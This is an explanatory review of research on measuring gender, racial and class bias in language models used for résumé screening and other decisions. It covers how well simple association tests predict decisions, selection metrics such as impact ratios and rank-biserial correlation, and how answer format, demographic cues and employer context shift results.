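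If the longer tasks really are this unrelated, no general bias score can predict all of them well, however cleverly someone designs it. Suppose there are $k$ tasks and the average correlation between pairs of them is $\rho$. The average correlation between any single score and the $k$ tasks can't be higher than:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

The average for the three tasks is about 0.09, so the limit is 0.63. With the same average, the limit would be 0.43 for ten tasks and would approach 0.3 as the number of tasks grows. The score that reaches the limit is the average of the tasks' own standardised scores, so calculating it would mean running every task.

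These correlations are also imprecise because they come from at most nine models. The data are compatible with a true average of 0.5, which would raise the limit for three tasks to 0.82. A general score might then be good enough for a first comparison of models, but a user with one task in mind would still do better to test that task.

Two recent papers also suggest that a model's bias depends heavily on the task. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B was the most biased of three small models when it had to choose from set answers and the least biased when it could answer freely. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. The models' average bias score was 27.23 when they wrote stories, 4.67 when they explained a term and 1.48 on exam-style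 questions. A low bias score on the exam questions therefore did not mean unbiased stories, although the models that looked most biased on those questions may still have written the most biased stories.

### Predictions within one model

The evidence for simple tests is stronger when researchers compare occupations within one model. For each size of Llama 2, Lum and colleagues tested whether the occupations with the most gendered results on the short test also had the most gendered results in the longer tasks. When they averaged results over ten wordings of each prompt, all nine correlations for skew were positive, ranging from 0.33 to 0.66. Correlations for the stereotype score ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 for personas and English exercises, but were negative for bedtime stories, from −0.65 to −0.20.

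The negative figures may come from an overall lean towards one gender. If a model's short answers lean male and its stories lean female, male jobs will look more stereotyped on the short test and female jobs more stereotyped in the stories. This can happen even if both tests rank the occupations the same way from most male to most female.

The paper plays down these results, saying that the correlations across occupations still tend to be close to zero. That is a fair description of the 108 correlations it reports, taken together. But half of them compare a single wording on one side with an average of ten on the other, and these are much lower than the other half. It is unclear why, since the correlations are often substantial when both sides use one wording or both use ten.

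Correlations across occupations are probably easier to find than correlations across models. If every model makes carpenters male and nurses female, the simple test and the longer task will both show this large difference between jobs, but the resulting correlation doesn't help anyone choose between models.

*When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reports an even stronger relationship within models, in a task closer to the recruiter's. The researchers took introductions from Wikipedia biographies, replaced each person's name with one from another country, and had models summarize the otherwise unchanged text. When they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard as Naoki Tsukahara, a summary by the model BART said he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father, although the text still said he was from France.

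Their simple test had the model fill in the country in a sentence like "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___". The more often it matched names to their usual country, the stronger its association between names and nationality. The table compares this with how often the summaries wrongly gave the nationality that the new name suggested:

| Origin of the names | BART: country matched | BART: wrong in summaries | PEGASUS: country matched | PEGASUS: wrong in summaries |
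|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Across 15 nationalities, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for each model. It was 0.91 and 0.94 when the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other collections of articles. With only 15 nationalities, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.93, but the result is still much firmer evidence than the seven-model comparison.

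The simple test probably worked because it measured the same association that caused the errors. A model that links the name Naoki Tsukahara to Japan can wrongly describe someone with that name as Japanese in a summary. Such an error could also matter in hiring, for example if a recruiter read that a French applicant was Japanese and assumed she would need a work permit.

But the score didn't determine how many errors there would be. PEGASUS copied longer passages from the biographies and made far fewer errors than BART. It matched the country for Asian names 44% of the time, more often than BART did for African names, but its error rates for Asian and African names were similar. Ladhak and colleagues also fine-tuned BART with a method that changes fewer of the model's parameters, which cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Both versions started from the same model and so had the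 same score on the simple test, which therefore couldn't have helped anyone choose between them.

### From associations to decisions

The most direct evidence that a simple test can predict a chatbot's decisions comes from Bai and colleagues, the researchers who found little bias when they put the 70 yes/no decisions to GPT-4. They gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The bias score adds the share of Julia's words that are about home to the share of Ben's words that are about work, and subtracts 1. If GPT-4 gives Julia six home words and two work words, and Ben one home word and five work words, the score is:

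$$\frac{6}{8} + \frac{5}{6} - 1 \approx 0.58$$

A score of 1 means that every word follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. The models then wrote short profiles of the two people and made a decision about them, such as who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management.

In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the model had a 50% chance of deciding against the marginalised group at a score of 0, it would have a 73% chance at a score of 1. The relationship was statistically clear, and the association score predicted decisions better than an embedding-based score did.

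However, the design made a relationship easy to find. To pair each association score with a decision, Bai and colleagues put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4 gave Julia the home words before choosing who should lead the wedding workshop. It may simply have stayed consistent with its earlier answer. Running the tests in separate conversations and comparing average results for each stereotype would avoid this problem.

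The researchers also deliberately had both tasks cover the same subjects, because mismatched tests may have hidden relationships in earlier work. They acknowledge that this may limit the decision task's ecological validity. Shared material can make a large difference to results. An earlier study had found that a measure of a model's internal bias correlated strongly with bias in its applications when both used the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took the internal measure from a different dataset and found that it explained only 2.5% of the variation.

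The tests also differed in where they found no bias. On average, the eight models showed no association bias for Asian and Hispanic names but made biased decisions about people with those names. For body weight, they showed association bias but did not make biased decisions. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, whereas bias in decisions seemed unrelated to model size.

Assigning people to workshops is also an unusual task to give a chatbot. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an early version of the study, Jessica (2024) suggests judging demonstrations of bias partly by how often the task is likely to come up, and gives summarising and ranking résumés as an example. Bai and colleagues recommend the word test as a first indicator of where to look for problems. Their results support that use better than they support using the word test in place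 of a test of the recruiter's task.

More recent models still show such associations. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), all the models linked a Dutch street dialect to names that suggest a migration background, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 showed some of the strongest associations. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models showed no bias when asked directly, but in word tests they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Neither finding shows that the models would treat anyone differently in a decision.

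*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested association and decisions separately in eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In the association test, a model had to divide 100 points among possible universities or schools for a person, given only the surname. In the decision test, it scored invented candidates for a job, a university place, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each candidate appeared with different surnames but the same evidence.

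Seven of the eight models gave clearly more high-status points to upper-class surnames than to common ones, but these surnames made almost no difference to the models' decisions. For five models, the results ruled out an effect of more than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Gemini 3.6 Flash was one of those five, even though it had the largest association (62 points). Llama 4 Maverick had one of the smallest associations (7 points), but it was the only model whose decisions significantly favoured upper-class surnames, by about 0.1 standard deviations.

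Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. This estimate is as imprecise as the comparison by Lum and colleagues. Abdullah X also found a correlation of 0.07 across 80 combinations of surname pair and model. If those combinations were independent, the true correlation would probably be below 0.3. A higher correlation would have been hard to detect anyway, because the decisions showed so little bias.

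A model can have a strong association without making biased decisions, at least when it has good evidence about the candidate. Every profile contained four relevant pieces of evidence. Similarly, GPT-4's salary offers for lawyers no longer differed much by gender once the prompt gave a prior salary. The decisions were also given as scores, which leave less room for bias than a written summary, where a model chooses which parts of a career to mention and how to describe them.

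## Why can equal average scores lead to unequal selection?

A score describes one candidate, but a recruiter with 200 résumés and time for five phone calls has to choose among the applicants. Whether he phones an applicant depends on how many others the model scores higher. A score of 80 out of 100 might rank her second for one job and 60th for another.

Many bias tests compare scores but don't examine who would be selected. Tamkin and colleagues compared groups' average log odds of a "yes", and Gaebler and colleagues compared average ratings. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a limited sum of money, notes that earlier audits left out both this task and ranking. Even if two groups have the same average score, one group could fill all five places on the recruiter's list.

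### Measures of selection

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its candidates whom the employer chooses. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports selection rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants in data from pymetrics, a hiring-assessment company, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.90.

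The *demographic parity gap* is one group's selection rate minus another's. In the pymetrics data, it is 5.8 percentage points. The *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference calculated only for qualified candidates.

These measures can give different results for the same decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. The employer hires 20 men and 10 women, all of them qualified. The demographic parity gap is 10 points and the impact ratio is 0.5, but the equal opportunity gap is zero because half the qualified people in each group were hired. When a researcher gives both groups the same résumés and changes only the names, differences in qualifications can't explain a demographic parity gap.

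### Same average, different spread

Suppose a model scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups average 0.70 and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, but the standard deviation is 0.10 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The employer interviews everyone above a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Selected from A | Selected from B | Demographic parity gap (A minus B) | Impact ratio |
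|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 67 | 1 | +6.5 points | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 933 | 999 | −6.5 points | 0.93 |

The two groups have the same average score in every row. A cutoff of 0.85 is 1.5 standard deviations above group A's average but 3 above group B's, so almost nobody from group B reaches it. With a cutoff of 0.55, group A does worse because it has more very low scores. Even if group B's average rose to 0.72, only about 5 of its members would score above 0.85.

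A model could produce such a pattern if it judged groups by different standards. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that demographics had no significant average effect on the scores a model gave to freelancers, but that the model weighted freelancers' characteristics differently depending on their group. If experience raises men's scores more than women's, and inexperience lowers them more, men's scores will be more spread out, but the two averages may still be equal.

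### Small average gaps

The average gap can also mislead when the spreads are equal, because its effect depends on how selective the employer is. In the study by Gaebler and colleagues, average ratings differed by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, a gap of that size would have these effects:

| Selected from lower-scoring group | Selected from higher-scoring group | Demographic parity gap | Impact ratio |
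|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 0.86 |
| 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 points | 0.75 |
| 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | 0.63 |

As places become scarcer, the demographic parity gap shrinks but the impact ratio gets worse. For a selective employer, reporting only the gap can therefore make a model look fairer than reporting only the ratio would.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by researchers at a hiring-software vendor, calculated impact ratios from the share of each group that scored above the median. GPT-4o's ratio for race was 0.774, while the vendor's own model had ratios of at least 0.906. But a median cutoff selects half of all applicants. If two groups were the same size and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a ratio of 0.906 at the median would fall to about 0.75 for an employer who interviews only the top 5 of 200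 applicants.

In *AgentFairBench*, a Claude Sonnet model scored invented job applicants out of 100 and decided whether to advance each one. The highest and lowest group averages differed by less than 3 points, but the model advanced 64.6% of applicants with Black women's names and 50.0% of those with white men's names, an impact ratio of 0.774. This was the only test condition of 34 with a ratio below 0.8, and it used only 24 profiles, so chance may have contributed.

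### Ten models and two tasks

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested whether common bias measures predict unequal selection. They gave ten models a job description and a résumé and asked for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the candidate was a good fit. They then ranked the candidates by the probability of a "Yes". The test was simplified, but they used its results to fill a limited number of places.

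The researchers had GPT-3.5 write six résumés of varying strength for each of four jobs, and added names that each signalled one of eight combinations of race and gender. They simulated 1,800 rounds of selection. Each round had one candidate from each group, and the *k* highest-scoring candidates were selected, with *k* from 1 to 5. In a second task, the models graded English essays by first-language speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries on a scale from 1 to 5.

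For each model, group and job or essay topic, Cyberey and colleagues calculated several bias measures relative to white men or first-language speakers. They then correlated each measure with the gaps in who won:

| Bias measure | Résumés: demographic parity gap | Résumés: equal opportunity gap | Essays: demographic parity gap | Essays: equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
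| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure how much two groups' score distributions differ, but not which group scores higher. The rank-biserial correlation, which the researchers recommend, compares candidates' ranks instead of the size of their scores.

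The average score gap predicted selection well for essays but hardly at all for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this is because the résumé scores were strongly skewed, with a long tail of low scores, while the essay scores were more balanced. One very low score can lower a group's average without affecting who ranks first. For example, a group with scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10 has a much lower average than a group with 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, but it takes the top two places.

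Bunched scores are a related problem because tiny differences then decide the order. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed other AI models for a role. All ten candidates in one pool at first got 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality, so the researchers had to tell the interviewer to compare the candidates side by side.

Skew is a plausible explanation for the résumé result, but Cyberey and colleagues didn't test it by changing the shape of the scores. Comparing averages can also fail to show unequal selection when scores aren't skewed. Groups A and B had normally distributed scores, and the gap between their averages still didn't reveal a difference of 67 people to 1.

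An employer who buys the model with the smallest average gap could end up with one that selects groups less equally than another model would. Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by each bias measure and compared these rankings with the models' actual order in the simulation when there were two places. For résumés, the rank-biserial ranking was close to the actual order, but the other measures often ranked more biased models as fairer. Those other measures could also mislead the employer about who loses out. When Gemma 7B screened financial analysts, all these measures understated the harm to white women.

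### Does the rank-biserial correlation solve the problem?

To calculate the rank-biserial correlation, a researcher takes every possible pair of one candidate from group A and one from group B. If $f$ is the share of pairs in which the group A candidate scores higher and $u$ is the share in which the group B candidate does, then:

$$RB = f - u$$

It runs from −1, when every group B candidate beats every group A candidate, to +1, when the reverse is true. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the equivalent formula $1 - 2U/(n_1 n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes and $U$ counts the pairs one group wins.

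Suppose group A's three candidates score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and group B's three all score 0.7. Both averages are 0.7. Group A's best candidate wins three of the nine pairs and the other two lose six, so the rank-biserial correlation is 3/9 − 6/9, or −0.33. This suggests that the model disadvantages group A, but whether it does depends on the number of places:

| Places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Demographic parity gap (A minus B) |
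|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | +33 points |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | −33 points |
| 4 | 33% | 100% | −67 points |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | −33 points |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Group A wins when the employer chooses one person and loses badly when he chooses four. No single number can describe both cases. The rank-biserial correlation is in fact a kind of average over them. For a pool of $N$ candidates from two groups, with $\Delta DP(k)$ as the demographic parity gap when there are $k$ places:

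$$RB = \frac{2}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Delta DP(k)$$

The gaps in the table add up to −100 points, or −1, and 2/6 of that is −0.33. The formula works because a candidate in position $r$ gets a place whenever there are at least $r$ places. The sum of the gaps therefore gives the difference between the groups' average positions, which determines how many pairs each group wins.

This explains why the rank-biserial correlation tracks selection better than average scores do, and also why it can fail. For the recruiter who phones 5 people out of 200, it gives a shortlist of 5 no more weight than a shortlist of 150. It also fails in the example with unequal spreads. Random members of groups A and B are equally likely to outscore each other, so the correlation is zero, even though a cutoff of 0.85 selects 67 people from one group and 1 from the other.

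In the data of Cyberey and colleagues, the measure remained correlated with selection outcomes as the number of places rose from one to five, while the average gap's correlation for résumés never exceeded 0.19. But they calculated those outcomes from the same model scores as the bias measures, not from recruiters' choices. The correlation of 0.86 therefore shows that two summaries of the same scores agree, which isn't predictive validity. The poor result for the average gap is more convincing, because its correlation was weak even though it was calculated from the same scores as the outcomes.

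The ten models, which include Llama 2 and early versions of Gemma, are also long outdated. And choosing up to five of eight candidates is much less selective than choosing five of 200.

Later researchers have added measures that cover only the top of the list. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) uses the rank-biserial correlation to show which group a model favours, and also measures how much the top *k* changes when the candidate's group changes. The paper adds this second measure because changes deep in the ranking dominate the average shift in position but have little practical effect.

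*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of jobs in which at least one of a group's résumés gets the highest score. The 41 résumés for each job have the same qualifications, so a model that scored only qualifications would give them all the same score, and every group would reach 100%. The measure suits an employer who interviews only the top scorers, but it doesn't show how far below the top score the other résumés are.

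### Ties and unstable shortlists

A model may rate two candidates equally and still have to choose one, because an employer with one opening can't accept a tie. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates from different demographic groups. When the models could decline to choose, Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 95% of the software-engineering pairs and GPT-5 for 98%. When they had to choose, GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Across the models, white men generally had the lowest selection rates. A test that allowed ties would have missed most of these differences.

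Adding one line to a CV can also change a shortlist while average scores stay the same. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs for 11 jobs, then score them again with an added line such as "Gender: Female" or a name. Neither model showed a significant difference in average scores between groups. But between 24.5% and 50.0% of the CVs in GPT-6 Luna's top five dropped out, depending on the line added. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range was 3.7% to 14.8%.

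These changes are not good evidence of discrimination. With GPT-6 Luna, adding "Gender: Male" and adding "Gender: Female" each removed 37.0% of the shortlisted CVs. But when the researchers scored unchanged CVs repeatedly, a typical run still left out 29.6% of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five and 18.3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, partly because the models' coarse scores often produced ties at the cutoff. An applicant from any group could therefore lose an interview because of which run the employer happened to use.

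This instability also makes real bias harder to detect. Adding a line that said the candidate was Asian removed 50.0% of the CVs GPT-6 Luna had shortlisted, while a line that said the candidate was white removed 38.9%. The shortlists held about 55 CVs, so the difference is around six people and could easily be noise. Ul Haq and colleagues could measure much smaller effects in JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, because its shortlists changed by only 2.9% between runs. JEV's average scores differed by at most 0.37 points out of 100, but the added lines removed up to 8.2% of its shortlisted CVs.

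### Averaging over jobs

An average can also hide differences between jobs, even when researchers measure selection directly. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed rankings of equally qualified white and Black men by GritLM, a model that compares embeddings of résumés and job descriptions. For the top 50 candidates, the impact ratio averaged 0.763, but it ranged from 0.042 to 1.0 across individual screenings and was below 0.8 in 55% of them.

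Some of these low ratios would occur without any bias, because each ratio is always the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. If a lottery picked 50 people from a pool of 40 white men and 40 Black men, the ratio would average about 0.88 and fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. GritLM's results are clearly worse than a lottery's, but a single ratio below 0.8 would be weak evidence that a model is biased.

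Using several measures makes a researcher less likely to miss a problem but more likely to get a false alarm. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine measures to an example set of 100 candidates. Score changes and top-*k* results were acceptable for every demographic change tested, but two measures, one of how far candidates moved in the ranking and one of ranking quality, gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings was for the neutral résumés, which contained no demographic cue. An employer who interviews five people per job would do better to decide in advance that the main measure is who reaches the top five, and to repeat the ranking often enough to know how much that list changes by chance.

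## How much do format, demographic cues and context change the result?

Repeating a ranking shows how much a shortlist changes by chance. But before the first run, a researcher chooses the format of the model's answers, how to indicate an applicant's race or gender, and how much information to include about the employer. Another researcher could make different choices and get a different result from the same model.

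Some choices in a test's design, such as how the answer options are labelled, should make no difference. If a model favours men when the options have letters and women when they have numbers, the test is unreliable, and neither result can count as the model's bias. Other choices determine how closely the test matches the setting where the model would be used. A real employer has a name, a location and more applicants than jobs. If a model treats applicants equally only until the prompt includes these details, a test without them may be reliable, but it isn't valid for that employer. Averaging over answer formats makes the test more reliable, but making it valid for that use requires adding the missing details.

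### Letters, numbers and bullets

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer format matters. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks. One was BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), in which a model reads about people from different groups and answers questions such as which of them did something wrong. When the text doesn't give the answer, the model should say that it can't tell. BBQ's bias scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The other, Difference-Awareness, tests whether a model recognises when it should treat groups differently.

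The researchers presented the answer options in 11 ways, such as letters, numbers, bullets or no list at all, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. That made 22 versions with the same content. They ran each version five times and calculated how much of the variance in a model's scores came from the version, as opposed to random differences between runs. The middle column gives the median over all combinations of model and question category:

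| Score | Variance from the version | After allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, text gives the answer | 55% | 44% |
| BBQ, text doesn't give the answer | 61% | 52% |
| Difference-Awareness, difference score | 90% | 88% |
| Difference-Awareness, context score | 85% | 81% |

The last column corrects their figures. With 22 versions and five runs of each, the version would appear to explain about 19% of the variance even if it made no difference, because averages of five runs differ slightly by chance. The effect is still large after the correction, and it was statistically significant in about nine out of ten cases.

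But these percentages compare the effect of format only with the noise between runs, which can be tiny, so they don't measure how far a score moves. If a model always scored 0.010 with letters and 0.012 with numbers, format would explain 100% of the variance, even though the difference would be too small to matter.

For GLM 4.7 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), the gender-identity score on questions with a stated answer ranged from 0.091 to 0.224 in absolute value, so the model looked biased in every version of the test. Its score for physical appearance ranged from 0.122 to almost zero, so a researcher could have reported a clear bias or none at all, depending on the version used.

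Tang and colleagues also report that some scores changed sign, and that in one pair the larger score was 57 times the size of the smaller. But in every reversal they list for GLM 4.7 Flash, one of the two scores is within 0.005 of zero. It therefore seems more likely that the bias disappears in some formats than that it reverses.

The effect on rankings is more worrying for anyone choosing a model. In the categories the researchers plotted, models routinely moved between the top and bottom of the ranking when the format changed. An employer who picked the least biased model using one version of the test might have picked a different one using another.

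The 70-decision test seemed more robust, because Claude 2 kept favouring the same groups when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the questions. This is compatible with the less stable results from other tests. Tamkin and colleagues changed the description of the person but always asked for a yes or no, and they averaged over many decisions. A large average bias can also halve without changing direction, whereas a small change can reverse a bias near zero. The direction of a large effect is therefore easier to trust than its exact size or the ranking of models with similar scores.

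### Conversations between two copies of a model

Tang and colleagues propose using the questions to start conversations instead of scoring the answers. Two copies of a model discuss a question. One has an identity, such as "You are a Black physician", and the other has none. When they disagree, the researchers record how often each adopts the other's answer in the next round. They ran 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models, using questions from three benchmarks, including the 70-decision test.

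In 10 of the 48 combinations of model and identity, giving the model the identity made it significantly less likely to yield to the other speaker on all three benchmarks. No identity made any model significantly more likely to yield on all three. In some models, copies with a Black, older or female identity yielded less than copies with a white, young or male one. GLM 4.7 Flash also yielded more often when told that the other speaker was Black than when told that the speaker was white.

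These results are stable across question sets, but it is unclear whether they are stable across formats. The researchers used one format for every conversation, in which the model saw no list of options and gave its reasons before its answer. They argue that any effect of the format cancels out because each result compares two conversations in the same format, but this is true only if the format affects both identities equally. Changing the format changed BBQ's bias scores a lot, and those scores also reflect how a model treats different groups.

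The conversations aren't obviously closer to real use either. Recruiters don't ask two copies of a chatbot to argue, and the identity belongs to a speaker rather than to an applicant the model is judging. The design might suit AI agents that negotiate for people, and in one version the model is told that it is the assistant of a person from a certain group. But we can't infer anything about who gets an interview from greater stubbornness in a debate.

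### The same model in a chatbot

Researchers usually send their prompts through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model. A company's screening tool would also use an API. A recruiter who pastes résumés into ChatGPT uses the chatbot's website or app, where the provider adds hidden instructions and perhaps other processing.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, with five runs each. Identical prompts were sent through the API and the chatbot interface between March and May 2026. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether models side with the user too readily.

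BBQ was the only test of social bias. These are the shares of 200 BBQ questions that each system answered correctly:

| System | Through the API | In the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
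| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% |

GPT 5.3 Instant went from sixth place to first, while the other six kept their order. Someone choosing between the two GPT models would have picked a different one depending on how they accessed them. Several scores are very close, so small changes can easily move a system a few places.

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, whether it follows a stereotype, contradicts one or says "can't tell" when the text gave the answer. A fall of two points could come from any mixture of these, so the table doesn't show that chatbots are more biased than the models behind them.

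The cause of the gap is also unclear. Adding approximate copies of the chatbot's hidden instructions to the API prompts hardly changed the average difference in accuracy. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of the cases tested. The researchers couldn't verify that the API and the chatbot ran exactly the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from differences between versions.

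An API test is realistic for a company that builds its own screening tool, but it is only a proxy for a recruiter who uses a chatbot, even if the researcher copies the recruiter's prompt word for word.

### Signals of the same group

Demographic cues are harder to classify as something that should or shouldn't matter. In principle, a name and a label give the model the same fact. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models treat them as equivalent.

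They took requests for advice from an existing collection and generated many variations of them. The users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for or whether someone had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They signalled these in four ways:

- a note in the chatbot's memory with the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a note that states the group, such as "User is a Black male"
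- an earlier conversation that someone from the group had with a language model
- a request in African American English instead of standard English (for race only)

The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The type of cue used to signal a user's race affected the answers more than which race it signalled. Responses to Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while responses to users of the same race had an average correlation of only 0.66 when the type of cue differed.

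In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about race, each with a statistically clear difference. Conclusions about gender also reversed in eight of the nine. For salary advice, the direction of the difference reversed between cues in all three models, for both race and gender, so a salary test that uses only names may get the direction wrong for users who reveal their group in some other way.

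Tonneau and colleagues then used the direction most cues agreed on as the reference. A test with a single cue would have contradicted it in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. At most half of the cues can disagree with the majority, so a third is a high rate. Still, with this many prompts, even small differences are statistically clear. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no racial gap, and the largest dialect gaps, in OLMo 2, were between 4% and 8%.

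One reason for the inconsistency is that models often don't pick up the cue. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, this is how often they recognised a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated group | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

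These figures help explain why Tamkin and colleagues found smaller effects with names than with labels. A near-zero result with first names may mean only that the model didn't connect the names with a group. This problem may be smaller in hiring tests, since Gaebler and colleagues found that models usually identified the intended race and gender from a full application.

Demographic cues also carry other information. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and adds new topics, while a change of dialect alters the grammar of the request. OLMo 2 never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' answers did, so it must have been responding to the wording rather than to a conclusion about race.

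Dialect is a poor cue for testing whether a model penalises people for being Black, because too much else changes with it. But it belongs in a test of whether Black users get worse advice, because some of them write that way, and a lower salary figure harms them just as much even if the model never inferred their race.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the results for each separately, and checking what else each cue changes. For the recruiter's 200 résumés, the relevant cues are those found in résumés, such as names, colleges and clubs. An average over all kinds of cue would be less useful to him, because if the model treated names equally, the average could hide a bias against graduates of one college.

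### Company details and selective hiring

A hiring prompt can also leave out nearly everything about the job. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested the effect of adding some of this information.

Karvonen and Marks began with a design in which earlier researchers had removed bias by adding a simple instruction. The model acts as a screening agent, reads a real IT résumé and answers yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. The same résumé appears with names and pronouns that suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also contains one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a long statement on fair hiring, and they averaged the results over the four.

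In this simple setting, the instructions seemed sufficient. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, showed almost no difference by race or gender, and four open-weight models showed differences of at most about two percentage points. The researchers then told the models that the job was at Meta, named the locations and pasted in text about the company's culture from its careers page. In another variation, they told the models that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and to accept only roughly the top 10%.

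For the commercial models, the racial gap in interview rates changed as follows:

| Prompt | Gap in favour of Black applicants |
|---|---|
| Résumé without company details, yes/no only | close to zero |
| Meta details, yes/no only | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta details, brief reasoning before the answer | none measurable |
| Meta details, brief reasoning, top 10% only | gap returns |

The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to be so selective. Among the open-weight models, Mistral Small 24B's gap changed the most, from 2 points to 11. Gaps reached 12 points in the averaged results and 15 for some combinations of model, context and anti-bias instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

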